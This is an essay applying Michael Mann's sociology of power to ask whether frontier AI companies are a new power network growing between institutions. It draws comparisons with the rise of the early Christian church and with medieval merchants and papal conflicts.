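# Interstitial emergence: how new power networks grow between institutions, and whether frontier AI firms are one

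## Power networks, and the firms in question

Interstitial emergence is the sociologist Michael Mann's term for the growth of new networks of power in places that existing institutions do not effectively control. One of his cases is the merchants of medieval Europe, who built their own institutions under kings too weak to direct them. The question is whether the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are another such network, growing between today's institutions as the merchants did between crown, Church and manor.

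Mann (2006), in *The sources of social power revisited*, rejected the notion of a society as a container with one economy, one government and one culture, because the boundaries of the different kinds of power rarely coincide. A village in twelfth-century France lay inside a Church that covered western Europe, a lord's estate that covered a few parishes, and perhaps a wine trade that ran to Flanders. Hardly any of these stopped where the king's authority stopped. On Mann's view there are only power networks, which overlap and cross. A power network is a set of people and organizations, linked by regular exchange, command or belief, through which people pursue their goals. Nobody planned the whole, so there is no reason to expect the networks to cover everything, which makes it easier to picture a space "between institutions".

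This picture fits the present less well than it fits the Middle Ages, and Mann more or less admits it. In *An interview with Michael Mann*, Adereth reminded him that he had wanted to do away with the concept of society and had called it a "patterned mess". Mann replied that he had meant to provoke. Nation-states do have boundaries, he said, and the people inside them live under one body of law, with far more coherence than most earlier societies had. In the nineteenth century, large parts of the French population did not know that they lived in France. So gaps between institutions may be much harder to find in 2026 than they were in 1200.

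### Four sources of power

In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann defines power as the capacity to make others do what they would not otherwise do. He traces it to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. The sociologist Domhoff explains in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that Mann chose these four because they are the most useful bases for organizing people, whatever those people want, and not because they are the strongest human desires.

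Ideological power comes from the need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. The usual example is the medieval Catholic Church, which drew loyalty and money from across Europe by answering questions about guilt, death and the purpose of life. Mann gives special weight to ideologies that win converts from many networks at once and bind those converts into a new network.

Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume natural resources. Mann (1984) wrote in *The autonomous power of the state* that General Motors, for example, rules the assembly of automobiles and some of the life chances of its workers, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. A firm controls a function, and its managers try to extend it wherever there is demand, across borders if they can.

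Military power is organized violence, and it reaches further than government. Mann observed that Britain's 1982 expedition to the Falkland Islands could defeat Argentina, and could have done so again, but could not give the islands a political future. Political power is the central regulation of a territory. A European king around 1505 paid his household and a few counsellors, administered supreme justice, regulated trade across his borders, issued coin and occasionally went to war. Domhoff quotes Mann's estimate that this almost certainly took less than one percent of national wealth.

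Most social theorists use three sources of power and treat armies as part of the state. Schroeder, in his *Introduction* to a book of critical essays on Mann, calls the separation of military from political power contentious. Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, defends it by arguing that most past states did not control all the armed forces on their territory, that some armies made conquests no government directed, and that officers still sometimes overthrow the governments they serve. That seems right as history. For companies without soldiers, the separation has the narrower use of distinguishing what a government can do by force from what it can do by administration.

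Mann's list does not include knowledge, which matters a good deal when the candidates are research companies. Schroeder had proposed science as a third autonomous structure of modern society, alongside market capitalism and the state. Mann rejected the proposal. He answered that science has enormously increased what people can do together but gives scientists very little power over anyone, because they put it at the service of people who hold other kinds of power. His example is nuclear power, which scientists invented but economic, political and military leaders took over.

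If Mann is right, skill at building AI models does not by itself make a laboratory powerful. The laboratory has to turn that skill into one of his four sources of power, most obviously the economic one. But AI developers sell access to their product and have kept a good deal of control over it, whereas the 1940s physicists in his example did not sell access to their discovery or own the plants that made material for bombs. Mann conceded that science complicates his model.

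### Six words for how power works

Mann also uses pairs of terms to classify power by how it operates. Extensive power, such as that of a world currency, organizes large numbers of people over a wide territory. Intensive power, such as that of a monastery, draws a high level of commitment from the people involved. Organizations with both are formidable and have been rare.

Authoritative power works by command and conscious obedience, as in an army. Diffused power spreads without anyone giving an order, as when market prices constrain people, who often take the constraint for a fact of nature. A company normally has both kinds, since managers command the staff and customers adapt their habits to the product without being told to.

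Distributive power is power over other people. Collective power is the power people gain over nature or third parties by cooperating. Workers and employers compete for distributive power but need each other to gain collective power. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century, which Mann illustrates with the growth of world population from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010. Arguments about AI often conflate the two kinds of power. A tool that lets a hundred million people write software adds to collective power. The ability to decide who may use the tool, and on what terms, is distributive power, and this is what would make its owners a power in the sense that the merchants were.

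### How far a state can reach

Mann distinguishes two kinds of state power, and the difference between them determines how many gaps states leave. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with organized groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

A ruler can be free to act without consent yet have little capacity to carry out decisions. The Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any of his subjects, but his officials usually could not get hold of them. In the ancient Near East an army could march only about 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies, so even the rulers who claimed the most power governed through local notables. Modern governments are the reverse. They can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. They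 can also call up a mass of information on every resident and enforce a decision almost anywhere in the country within a day. But elected politicians do not seize their opponents' property or kill them, and people call it a coup when someone in office tries to.

Crossing the two kinds of power gives four types of state. They are ideal types, and the historical cases only approximate to them.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
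|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, Assyria, Persia | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

Feudal kings ruled through roads, courts and armed men that magnates, clerics and towns provided and controlled. Gaps were everywhere, and a new group could easily find one. Under an authoritarian state there should be almost none, since all significant power has to pass through the state's own chain of command. China's government is much closer to the authoritarian type than America's, so an answer for AI developers in one country may not hold for those in the other.

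Modern democracies are a hard case for the idea that power networks grow in gaps between institutions, because hardly any place or person in them is out of the government's reach. But Mann adds that these states are strong against individuals and weak groups and feeble against dominant ones, at least by historical standards. Officials can find, tax and inspect a large company, but they cannot simply order it to change course, because they have to get past courts, legislatures and voters. If there are gaps left for a company to grow in, they are more likely to be matters on which legislators have made no rule, or cannot agree on one, than places the state cannot reach.

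Schroeder points out that infrastructural power reaches upward as well as downward. The closer the ties between a state and its citizens, the more ways organized groups have to gain influence within the state. A company that answers to a ministry likewise has a way to influence it.

Mann also argued in 1984 that states have no techniques of power that belong to them alone. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple storehouses developed writing to keep accounts, and for a long time it served despots. After simpler alphabets came into common use around 1000 BC, traders, village priests and small trading peoples such as the Phoenicians adopted writing and came to rival the empires. States have borrowed techniques too, as when the Soviet state built its surveillance and accounting on methods that Western capitalist companies had pioneered. AI looks like a technique of this sort, useful to tax offices and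 trading houses alike, and nothing in Mann's history suggests that either side could keep it to itself for long.

Mann called his generalizations bolder for agrarian societies and more tentative for industrial ones. He left open whether the Industrial Revolution had ended the earlier pattern of states and private groups taking over each other's inventions.

### Frontier AI firms and compute

A frontier AI firm develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse and carry out long tasks in almost any field. In December 2026 the leading three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develops its models in its Google DeepMind division. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, also compete with them. Google had one of the world's largest advertising businesses long before it had a leading AI model. But OpenAI, founded in 2015, and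 Anthropic, founded in 2021, began as AI laboratories and grew into large companies within a few years, so they are a clearer test of whether a new power network has appeared.

All of them need compute, meaning specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting an enormous quantity of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and a large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, though better methods have also mattered a great deal. Serving customers takes compute too, because each answer requires fresh calculation. An AI company with twice the customers therefore needs roughly twice the chips, unless its engineers make the model more efficient, whereas a publisher can sell another copy of an electronic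 book at almost no cost. Researchers also want the same chips for experiments.

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so it has had to publish figures that show its scale. Its revenue had an annual run rate of about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects the sales of a short recent period over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the past year's actual sales. Actual revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, noted that growth had slowed. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reported a surprisingly large one-month increase in the later figures and a warning from the company that growth may slow sharply.

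Spending on compute decides whether such a company makes money. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to $5 billion of spending on short-term computing capacity. EconoTimes reported that the company has also signed longer-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. That is about eleven times its annual run rate. A medieval merchant house with debts on that scale would have looked both very powerful and very exposed.

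Control of Anthropic is not proportional to financial stake. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated purpose against profit, and it commits itself to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It is hard to judge from a share prospectus how much that purpose motivates the staff. But a company that recruits people to a cause as well as a salary has at least the beginnings of what Mann calls ideological power, as well as economic power.

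## What interstitial emergence is, and what it is not

Mann explained interstitial emergence in three pages of the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). The blog post *Interstitial Emergence* (2014) reproduces those pages. He argues that the boundaries of power networks don't match because of human needs. People need others to raise children, trade, worship and fight with, but not necessarily the same people for each.

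However, production needs shared norms, armed protection and courts that enforce agreements, so people build lasting institutions that tie these activities together. Power relations settle into stable rules, offices and organizations, a process called institutionalization. The further it goes, the closer the power networks come to forming a single society.

Mann argues that institutionalization is never complete because networks serve people's goals more directly than settled institutions do, so people keep extending the networks beyond what the rules cover. Sometimes they challenge an institution directly. At other times they intend no challenge and build where the institution has little hold, in its gaps and around its edges. The new relations that form there eventually have consequences for the old institutions that nobody anticipated.

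Institutionalization itself helps people outgrow existing institutions. Mann argues that its most permanent feature is the division of labour, which leaves producers, priests, soldiers and officials each with some control over their own means of power. Each group then develops those means for its own reasons and at a different pace from the others.

E-mail is a small modern example. In 1971 an engineer working on a computer network that the US Defense Department funded found a way to send messages between machines, though nobody had asked him to. His colleagues adopted it because it was convenient. None of them meant to compete with the post office, but the United States Postal Service has lost more than half its first-class mail since 2001.

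The e-mail case also fits a change that Mann made in 2012, in a new preface to the volume. He wrote of cracks "within and between" power organizations, so a new network can begin inside an old institution. He also qualified his earlier view that change comes in intermittent bursts, arguing that several chains of causes meet at the major turning points. Some are interstitial, but others come from old institutions that are changing more slowly. His example of slow change is the steam engine, which Newcomen introduced in 1713, Watt began tinkering with in 1763, and hundreds of designers improved piecemeal over 150 years. Such slow change makes the idea of interstitial emergence harder to apply, because if a state changes while a new network grows beside it, the network may have caused the change, or the state may have been heading that way already.

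### What Mann took from Marx and Mosca

The basic pattern comes from Karl Marx, who argued that the forces of economic production keep outgrowing the settled relations between classes, and that new classes arise as a result. Mann kept the idea of forces outgrowing settled relations but did not limit it to economic production. The Italian theorists Vilfredo Pareto and Gaetano Mosca had already argued that an elite's power could rest on resources other than economic ones.

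Mosca's list of such resources is broad. He wrote that a ruling class suffers dislocation if a new source of wealth develops, if knowledge gains practical importance, if a religion declines or a new one appears, or if new ideas spread. He saw all of history as a conflict between dominant groups, who try to monopolize political power and pass it to their heirs, and new forces that break in. On Mosca's account, a growing demand for what a group knows can by itself unsettle a ruling class. Mann did not go that far in his answer to Schroeder about science.

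Mann disagrees with Marx and Mosca mainly about where groups rise. In their theories, at least, elites and classes rise and fall within one society. Mann denies that societies are bounded wholes, and concludes that there is no point in sorting the causes of change into internal and external ones. A new group connects people who previously belonged to different networks, rather than climbing within a society or invading it from outside.

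Mann found this picture in Marx's history of the bourgeoisie, which he thought better than Marx's theory. As Mann reports it, the bourgeoisie emerged between the "pores" of feudal society. Townspeople linked up with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, and treated what these people owned as commodities. This created two overlapping networks, one with the boundaries of a medium-sized state and a much larger one that the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein called the world system. In Mann's view, the bourgeois revolution created new societies rather than changing the character of an existing one.

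Marx also used the image of gaps for people who transformed very little. In *Capital*, he placed the trading peoples of the ancient world in its interstices, like the gods whom the philosopher Epicurus placed in the spaces between worlds. In this view, a people can live in the gaps for centuries and leave the empires around it much as they were. A definition of interstitial emergence based only on whether a group grew in a gap would therefore be far too broad.

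### Four tests

The four tests below are a reconstruction from Mann's text, since he never wrote a checklist. His text contains nothing like the column on failures.

| Test | Basis in Mann's account | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| A gap | Networks grow between institutions and around their edges | An older institution planned the network, or could direct it while it grew |
| Means of its own | Groups have partly autonomous control over their means of power | The network collapses when one patron withdraws money, permission or protection |
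| Reach beyond older boundaries | The bourgeoisie joined people from several existing networks and created a wider one | The network stays inside one existing territory or organization |
| Reorganization | New relations have unanticipated consequences for old institutions | Old institutions change their policies but keep their offices, revenue, law and chain of command |

The reorganization test is stricter than Mann's wording, which requires only consequences. Almost any large industry has some consequences for government, as car makers did when they created a lot of work for transport ministries. If a new tariff or a favorable tax rule were enough, every successful lobby would count as interstitial emergence, and the term would have no use.

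All four tests are matters of degree. A network may depend on a patron for a tenth of its income or for nine tenths, and no exact line separates a change of policy from a change of structure. The tests are therefore better for comparing cases than for deciding whether a particular case qualifies.

The checklist leaves out founders' intentions, which are hard to establish, although Mann contrasts unintended growth with direct challenge. The heads of AI companies have publicly predicted for years that their products will transform economies and governments. The consequences can probably still be unanticipated, since someone can predict an upheaval without knowing which offices and laws it will alter. But these predictions count against any account in which everyone produces the result by accident.

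### Neighbouring ideas

Several established theories cover similar ground. Some of them compete with Mann's, in the sense that if they explain a case, his adds nothing.

Pareto's circulation of elites is the replacement of one ruling group by another, which can happen without any new network growing. After the French revolution of 1830, two bankers, Jacques Laffitte and Casimir Perier, headed the government in turn. They took over the existing system of ministries and prefects, so the people at the top changed much more than the institutions did. If technology executives became ministers and ran their departments as before, that would be circulation too.

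Delegation is the grant of power by a state to a private body through a charter, licence or contract. A company that runs a prison can lock people up because a government has contracted it to, and its authority over them ends with the contract. Delegation is the most serious rival explanation for AI firms, since a company can look independent while its power depends on the state's permission. The chartered trading companies are the hardest historical case to classify, because some of them gained more power than their charters gave them. In each case, it is useful to ask how much power the company would keep if the state withdrew the grant.

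Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. The established airlines benefited, but through an office that the government had set up and staffed. Capture changes whom an institution serves and can leave its structure intact. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI company to be a new power network.

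The sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam come closer to Mann in *A Theory of Fields* (2012). For them, a field is an arena in which groups take account of each other and compete over something they all agree is at stake. New fields form in social space that nobody has organized yet, and usually settle into an order of incumbents and challengers. One of their cases is the American market in mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from many households' loan repayments. A federal agency, Ginnie Mae, guaranteed the first modern ones in 1970, and private banks moved in later. So a state can start a new field, and a field can settle without changing the state. The AI industry is plainly a field, but it takes more to show that it is also a power network of Mann's kind.

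In *The Emergence of Organizations and Markets* (2012), John Padgett, Walter Powell and their contributors argue that new kinds of organization come from recombining existing networks, often when a practice moves from one domain to another and acquires a new use there. The first biotechnology companies, for instance, combined elements of university science, finance and commerce. This complements Mann's idea, which concerns where a new network finds room, by addressing what people make it from.

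The sociologist Erik Olin Wright used Mann's adjective "interstitial" for a political programme. In *Envisioning Real Utopias*, Wright (2009) distinguished interstitial processes, which happen in the cracks of a dominant power structure, from interstitial strategies, which people pursue to transform that structure. A worker-owned cooperative follows an interstitial strategy if its members hope that many such firms will one day displace capitalism. Wright contrasted these strategies, which largely bypass the state, with symbiotic strategies, which use the state, and ruptural strategies, which try to break with the existing order all at once. According to *Cracks in left strategy* (2025), anti-capitalist theorists have increasingly embraced the interstitial programme over the past two decades.

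Wright and Mann mean slightly different things by "interstitial", and the question about AI firms is worth asking only in Mann's sense. Wright assumed a system with one dominant logic, and called an activity interstitial if that logic does not directly govern it. By that standard a frontier AI firm is hardly interstitial, because it sells a product, raises capital and pays interest, which puts it at the centre of capitalism. Mann assumed several networks with different boundaries rather than a single system, so a firm can be thoroughly capitalist and still grow in a place that governments, armies or churches do not control.

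### The argument about AI firms

Put as premises, the case for treating frontier AI firms as an instance of interstitial emergence runs like this:

1. Frontier AI firms grew in a gap, on matters that no existing institution effectively controlled.
2. They have means of their own, which no single patron can simply withdraw.
3. Their network, including the compute alliances that supply it, reaches beyond older boundaries of territory and organization.
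4. The network can reorganize states.

If all four hold, these firms are a new power network of the kind Mann described, at an early or middle stage of its growth.

The premise that frontier AI firms reach beyond older boundaries is the easiest to grant and proves the least, because Coca-Cola also sells in some 200 countries and has not changed the chain of command in any of them. The claim about a gap is historical, so evidence about the firms' early years can settle much of it. The main rival explanation is delegation. The difficulty with the claim about means is that these firms rent or buy most of their compute from others, and even a rich company may not survive if its supplier refuses to serve it.

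The fourth premise is also weaker than the test behind it. We can check whether medieval kingdoms did reorganize, but the premise is only that AI firms can reorganize states, because the process, if there is one, is unfinished. That makes it much harder to refute. Anyone who asserts it should be able to name the offices, revenues or laws that would change and explain how a company would change them, because otherwise the claim is compatible with any outcome.

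AI firms can still be important even if one of the premises is false. If the first is false because governments in effect commissioned the industry, the firms may still be very powerful, but as arms of the state, and the policy question becomes how governments should supervise their contractors. If the fourth is false, the firms are a large industry with strong lobbyists. Which description is right affects what we should expect to happen next.

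### Gaps in hindsight

One objection to the idea of interstitial emergence is that "gap" may only be a label historians give afterwards to wherever a winner happened to start. A historian who knows that the merchants won can always find a gap they came through.

Mann's own record gives the objection some force. In the original volume he wrote that all the preconditions for Europe's economic breakthrough were in place by the year 800, roughly a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. Reviewers derided the claim. In 2012 Mann conceded that he had let enthusiasm overwhelm his sense, and that the preconditions had built up erratically over centuries. Conquest from the east might have stopped the process. He added that England would probably not have been in the lead if the Spanish Armada had succeeded in 1588, and he credited the Armada's defeat more to storms than to English seamanship.

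A historian can establish whether an institution controlled an activity at a given date without knowing what happened later, by checking who had the authority to forbid it, whether anyone tried, and whether people obeyed. Judging that a particular gap mattered does require hindsight, because every period is full of activities that nobody supervises, and most of them lead nowhere. Persidskaya (2021), in *Coherence of Social Processes in Topics of Social Order and Disorder*, takes a similar view of Mann's approach as a whole. She describes interstitial emergence as hard to predict or plan, and regards the approach as limited in its power to predict but useful for finding the factors and patterns in a process.

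AI firms pose the opposite problem. Their early years are recent and well documented, so it is relatively easy to check whether a gap existed, but nobody yet has the hindsight to say how much it mattered.

### Only the winners

Mann chose his cases from what he called the leading edge of power, the most advanced civilizations at any one time. Tooze remarks in *Empires at War* that the narrative always focuses there. This method suits a history of how human power grew, but it is poorly suited to finding out how often a new network between institutions goes on to reorganize its surroundings, because it mostly leaves out the networks that died out.

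Failures are easy to find. The file-sharing service Napster gathered tens of millions of users across national borders between 1999 and 2001, while copyright law on file sharing was still unclear. American courts then ruled against it, and it shut down within months. Napster had a legal gap to grow in and international reach, but no means of its own that could survive a court order.

Mann could hardly use comparison to explain Europe's breakthrough because, as he wrote in his 2012 preface to the second volume, there is no other original breakthrough to compare it with. Japan consciously adapted European institutions. The best he could do was compare Europe with imperial China, which might have industrialized first but did not. He rejected comparison in this case for practical reasons, not on principle. In the second volume, he systematically compared five leading countries, which had enough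 in common and enough differences to make this possible.

The objection therefore seriously weakens any forecast but does less harm to the concept. Mann's cases can show what interstitial emergence looks like when it succeeds, and an analyst can ask whether AI firms look like that, but the cases cannot show how likely success is. Anyone who argues that AI firms will reorganize states because the merchants did makes the mistake of generalizing from successes alone.

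### A metaphor without a mechanism

"They grew in the gaps" describes where a group grew, but does not explain why that group grew there and another did not, or how growth in a gap turns into pressure on a state. Tooze suggests that a French theorist might have developed Mann's idea of entwined powers into something deeper, whereas Mann preferred the plain phrase "patterned mess". According to Schroeder's summary of her essay, the sociologist Monica Prasad asks what Mann's general theory adds to economists' explanations of the 2008 financial crisis and concludes that it adds little.

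Mann mostly does not contest this. He told Adereth that he had never developed a strong theory and that his work offers an orienting model, which makes it flexible. In the 2012 preface to the first volume he went further, saying that the only propositions valid for all societies are banal. A critic would object to that flexibility, because an approach that can accommodate any outcome does not explain the one that occurred.

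Other scholars have worked on the missing mechanism. Furnari (2014), in *Interstitial Spaces*, studies how new practices begin in small settings where people from different institutional fields meet. They gather occasionally and informally around a shared activity, and for a while the habits of their own professions bind them less. A good example is the Homebrew Computer Club in California, where hobbyists and engineers met from 1975 and Steve Wozniak showed his first Apple computer. Padgett and Powell identify eight mechanisms by which new organizations arise. Somma argues that certain social mechanisms recur across world history while the practices that carry them change, and lists six, among them subordination, rebellion and commodification. If he is right, researchers can compare a medieval merchant house and an AI company by checking whether the same mechanism is at work in both, such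 as turning something people did not previously buy into a commodity, rather than relying on surface likeness.

Mann also offers more of a mechanism than his critics allow, although he does not present it as one. In the 2012 preface he observed that one kind of power often affects another through some peripheral feature that suddenly becomes important. Grasslands mattered to warfare because they fed horses for chariots and cavalry. An iron industry could matter because it made cannons, before anyone used it for other manufacturing. A new network forms when people combine such features. Similarly, graphics chips designed for video games turned out to suit the arithmetic of training neural networks.

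This is still not a theory that would let an observer identify in advance which bits and pieces matter. Interstitial emergence is therefore best used as a classification, with a separate causal explanation required for each case. For AI firms, that explanation has to cover how money, chips, customers and official dependence follow from one another.

### Fewer gaps than before

Nineteenth-century states, in Mann's phrase, "caged" much of their subjects' lives. As war grew costlier and governments built roads, schools and public health services, people organized nationally. If states have caged more of life since then, there may be nowhere left to apply interstitial emergence, a concept Mann developed from ancient empires and medieval kingdoms.

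The closing was slower than it sounds. Mann found that the state's share of the economy was no larger at the end of that century than at its beginning, because the economy had grown slightly faster than the state. Around 1890, President Harrison opened the White House front door himself on Sundays because the butler had the day off. The American government is much larger now, and most of the growth that the objection depends on happened in the twentieth century.

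A better reply is that states lost coherence as they grew. Schroeder explains that in Mann's account the nineteenth-century state took on many new functions and stopped answering to a single controlling group, so it behaved differently in each capacity. A tax authority, a defence ministry and a competition regulator may each have a firm hold on a company but make incompatible demands of it. So a company can gain room for manoeuvre where controls overlap, as well as where they are absent. But Schroeder also notes that Western states became more alike and regained some coherence after the Second World War, which partly weakens this reply.

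The anthropologist Timothy Earle, with Georgi Derlugian and William Reno, argues in an essay Schroeder also summarizes that leading groups have always evaded the constraints that lesser powers tried to put on them, especially in the twentieth century, when bureaucracies and information technology grew enormously. If so, the tools that left ordinary people fewer gaps to use also created new gaps for those who controlled the tools. This fits large technology companies rather well, but it is a claim about elites in general and would need evidence for each firm.

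A stronger version of the objection is that states create the gaps. Mann himself told Adereth that governments deregulated the financial markets because powerful people within each state thought it served their interests. The internet is a similar case. In 1996 the US Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, and large companies grew under that protection. When legislators deliberately leave an activity alone, they come close to delegating it.

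A better test of interstitial emergence than a government's purpose alone is whether the government can withdraw its permission with consequences it is willing to accept. Legislators seldom know what they are permitting. The members of Congress who voted in 1996 had small online services in mind, and none of them could have described a social network with three billion users. If a government can withdraw its permission on those terms, the company holds a revocable privilege. If it let a small company do something and finds ten years later that it cannot accept the consequences of stopping the now large company, the growth escaped its control, even though it permitted the activity at the start.

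## Churches and merchants: two rises through gaps

For most of two centuries, Roman emperors left Christians to provincial governors because the group was too small to matter. When an emperor ordered the whole empire to sacrifice to the gods, around 250, there were perhaps a million Christians, who had officers and funds and regularly wrote to one another. Medieval merchants started under much weaker rulers, few of whom could have suppressed them. Both groups changed how rulers governed, and rulers later brought both under control.

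### A sect in the towns

Rome built its roads for armies and kept the sea lanes open for grain ships, and Christian preachers travelled on both. Christianity Today's *Evangelism in the Early Church* dates the apostle Paul's missions to about AD 40 to 65. He wrote to congregations in Corinth, Thessalonica, Philippi and Rome, all ports or towns on a main road, while the countryside took far longer to convert. According to the Acts of the Apostles, he supported himself as a tentmaker, and a craftsman could usually find work and lodging among people of his own trade.

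The empire gave a weaver in Ephesus peace and a legal system, but no say in how he was governed and little help if he fell ill. Mann's explanation, in his first volume, is roughly that Rome drew people into one large world and then reserved its honors for a small elite. Christian congregations admitted slaves, women and foreigners, promised them eternal life, fed their poor and buried their dead. Around 251 the bishop of Rome counted 46 priests, seven deacons and more than 1,500 widows and poor people whom his church supported. The city's free grain, by contrast, went to registered male citizens whether or not they needed it.

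Each town had one bishop, with priests and deacons under him. Bishops wrote to each other, gave travellers letters of introduction so that strangers would take them in, and met in regional councils. At one council, in Carthage in 256, more than eighty North African bishops voted one by one. In Mann's terms, the church had both extensive and intensive power.

The government distrusted private associations of any kind. Around 110 the emperor Trajan refused to let Pliny, a governor in what is now northern Turkey, set up a fire brigade of 150 men, because such clubs tended to turn political. When Pliny asked what to do about Christians, Trajan told him to punish those who were properly accused and refused to recant, but not to go looking for them. The empire had the authority to forbid the churches, and used it, but it lacked the infrastructural power to enforce the ban, since a governor had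 a small staff and nothing like a police force. This counts as a gap under the first test, even though the empire's roads reached the places where the churches grew.

### Forty percent a decade

In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Rodney Stark, a sociologist who had studied the Mormons, modeled the spread of Christianity as compound growth. He assumed 1,000 believers in AD 40 and growth of 40 percent a decade, which gives 1,000 × 1.4^((year − 40) / 10) believers in any later year. At that rate, about 3.4 percent a year, the total doubles roughly every 21 years. FRDB Archives, an archive of a former internet forum, preserves the series. The figures here are rounded, and the population shares assume an empire of 60 million people.

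| Year | Christians | Share of the empire |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 150 | 40,000 | 0.07% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56% |

Stark's arithmetic shows that Christianity could have grown from a thousand people to tens of millions without mass conversions. Earlier authorities had assumed such conversions, perhaps helped by miracles, because they could not see how else it could have grown so much, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* relates. Stark also had a modern comparison in the Mormon church, which had been growing at about 43 percent a decade. Peter Turchin's blog compares this kind of growth to a chemical reaction that speeds itself up, because people convert people, and the more converts there are, the more likely an unbeliever is to meet one. Stark thought Christianity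 also grew because Christians died at lower rates than pagans in epidemics, mainly because they nursed their sick, as Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* notes. Much of the evidence for this comes from bishops, who were not neutral.

Historians disagree about almost every input to these growth estimates. Stark discounted the thousands of early converts that Acts reports, and the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman goes lower. The Ehrman Blog's *Playing with the Numbers of Christians* starts from about 20 followers who came to believe in the resurrection, which requires growth of 56 percent a decade to reach six million by 312. Starting from 10,000 Christians in AD 40 lowers the required rate to about 28 percent. The Roman historian Keith Hopkins checked Stark's figures for plausibility and accepted them for his own work, according to The Ehrman Blog's *Were Christians Statistically Insignificant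 in the First 200 Years*.

A constant rate is also unlikely. Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* quotes a version in which Ehrman puts growth at 300 percent a decade while Paul was alive and 60 percent a decade for the next forty years. Twenty people in AD 30 would then become 1,280 by 60 and about 8,400 by 100, close to Stark's figure for that year. After that, about 36 percent a decade is enough.

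A sceptic might worry more about the end point of Stark's curve than its start, because he picked his growth rate to reach it. Some historians had tentatively estimated that Christians made up a tenth of the empire around 300, and a curve drawn to pass through that guess cannot confirm it. The one partly independent check comes from the classicist Roger Bagnall's estimates for Egypt, which a colleague pointed out to Stark some years later. They rest largely on Christian names in surviving papyri and are fairly close to Stark's figures. But Egypt is one province, and converts often kept their pagan names.

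Growth also cannot have stayed at 40 percent a decade, because Christians would then have outnumbered the empire's whole population by about the year 367. A constant rate would also mean that imperial favour made no difference after the emperor Constantine took up the faith in 312, which is hard to believe when emperors were giving the churches money and land. Either growth was already slowing by then, or the figure for 300 is too high and the emperors were responsible for a good part of the growth. Nobody knows which is right, so it is unclear how much of its rise the church owed to its own means.

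### From persecution to office

Before 250, persecution of Christians was mostly local and occasional. Then the emperor Decius required every inhabitant to sacrifice to the gods and obtain a certificate, and some of these certificates survive from Egypt. Many Christians sacrificed, or bought a certificate without doing so, and asked to rejoin the church when the pressure eased. Valerian targeted clergy and church property in 257 and 258. From 303, Diocletian's government demolished churches and burned scriptures. Galerius, who had helped instigate that campaign, ended it in 311 as he was dying and asked the Christians to pray for him.

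The church therefore met the test of having its own means before it had a patron. Its network had survived attempts by three emperors to withdraw permission.

Constantine credited the Christian god with the victory that gave him Rome. In 313 he and his co-emperor Licinius agreed to return confiscated property to Christians. Constantine also exempted clergy from expensive civic duties, let churches inherit, and let litigants take civil disputes to a bishop. In 380 Theodosius ordered his subjects to hold the faith of the bishops of Rome and Alexandria, and in 391 and 392 he banned sacrifice and closed the temples to worship. These measures reorganized the empire's courts, tax exemptions and official cult. Christianity had begun about 280 years before Constantine, and for most of that time it had little visible effect on the state.

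The church kept some authority of its own, even if it had by now come to resemble a department of the empire. In 390 Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, refused the emperor Theodosius communion until he did public penance for a massacre by his troops. When the western empire fell apart in the fifth century, the bishops stayed, often as the most senior authority left in a town. By then there were also churches in Armenia, Persia, Ethiopia and Ireland, none of which Rome ruled.

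### Popes and territorial rulers

The Investiture Contest began as an argument over who appointed bishops. German kings governed largely through them, because bishops could read, held large estates and had no legitimate heirs to claim them. The king chose a bishop and handed him the ring and staff of his office. Pope Gregory VII condemned the practice in 1075, and a list of papal claims from that year includes the right to depose emperors.

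Henry IV of Germany answered by declaring Gregory deposed. Gregory excommunicated him and released his subjects from their oaths. The pope had few soldiers, but German princes who wanted to be rid of Henry now had a respectable reason to oppose him, and they threatened to elect another king. In January 1077 Henry waited three days outside the castle of Canossa in northern Italy to beg for absolution. In 1084 he took Rome and installed his own pope, and Gregory died in exile the next year. The two sides compromised at Worms in 1122, agreeing that the church would confer the ring and staff, and the emperor would attend elections in Germany and confer the lands.

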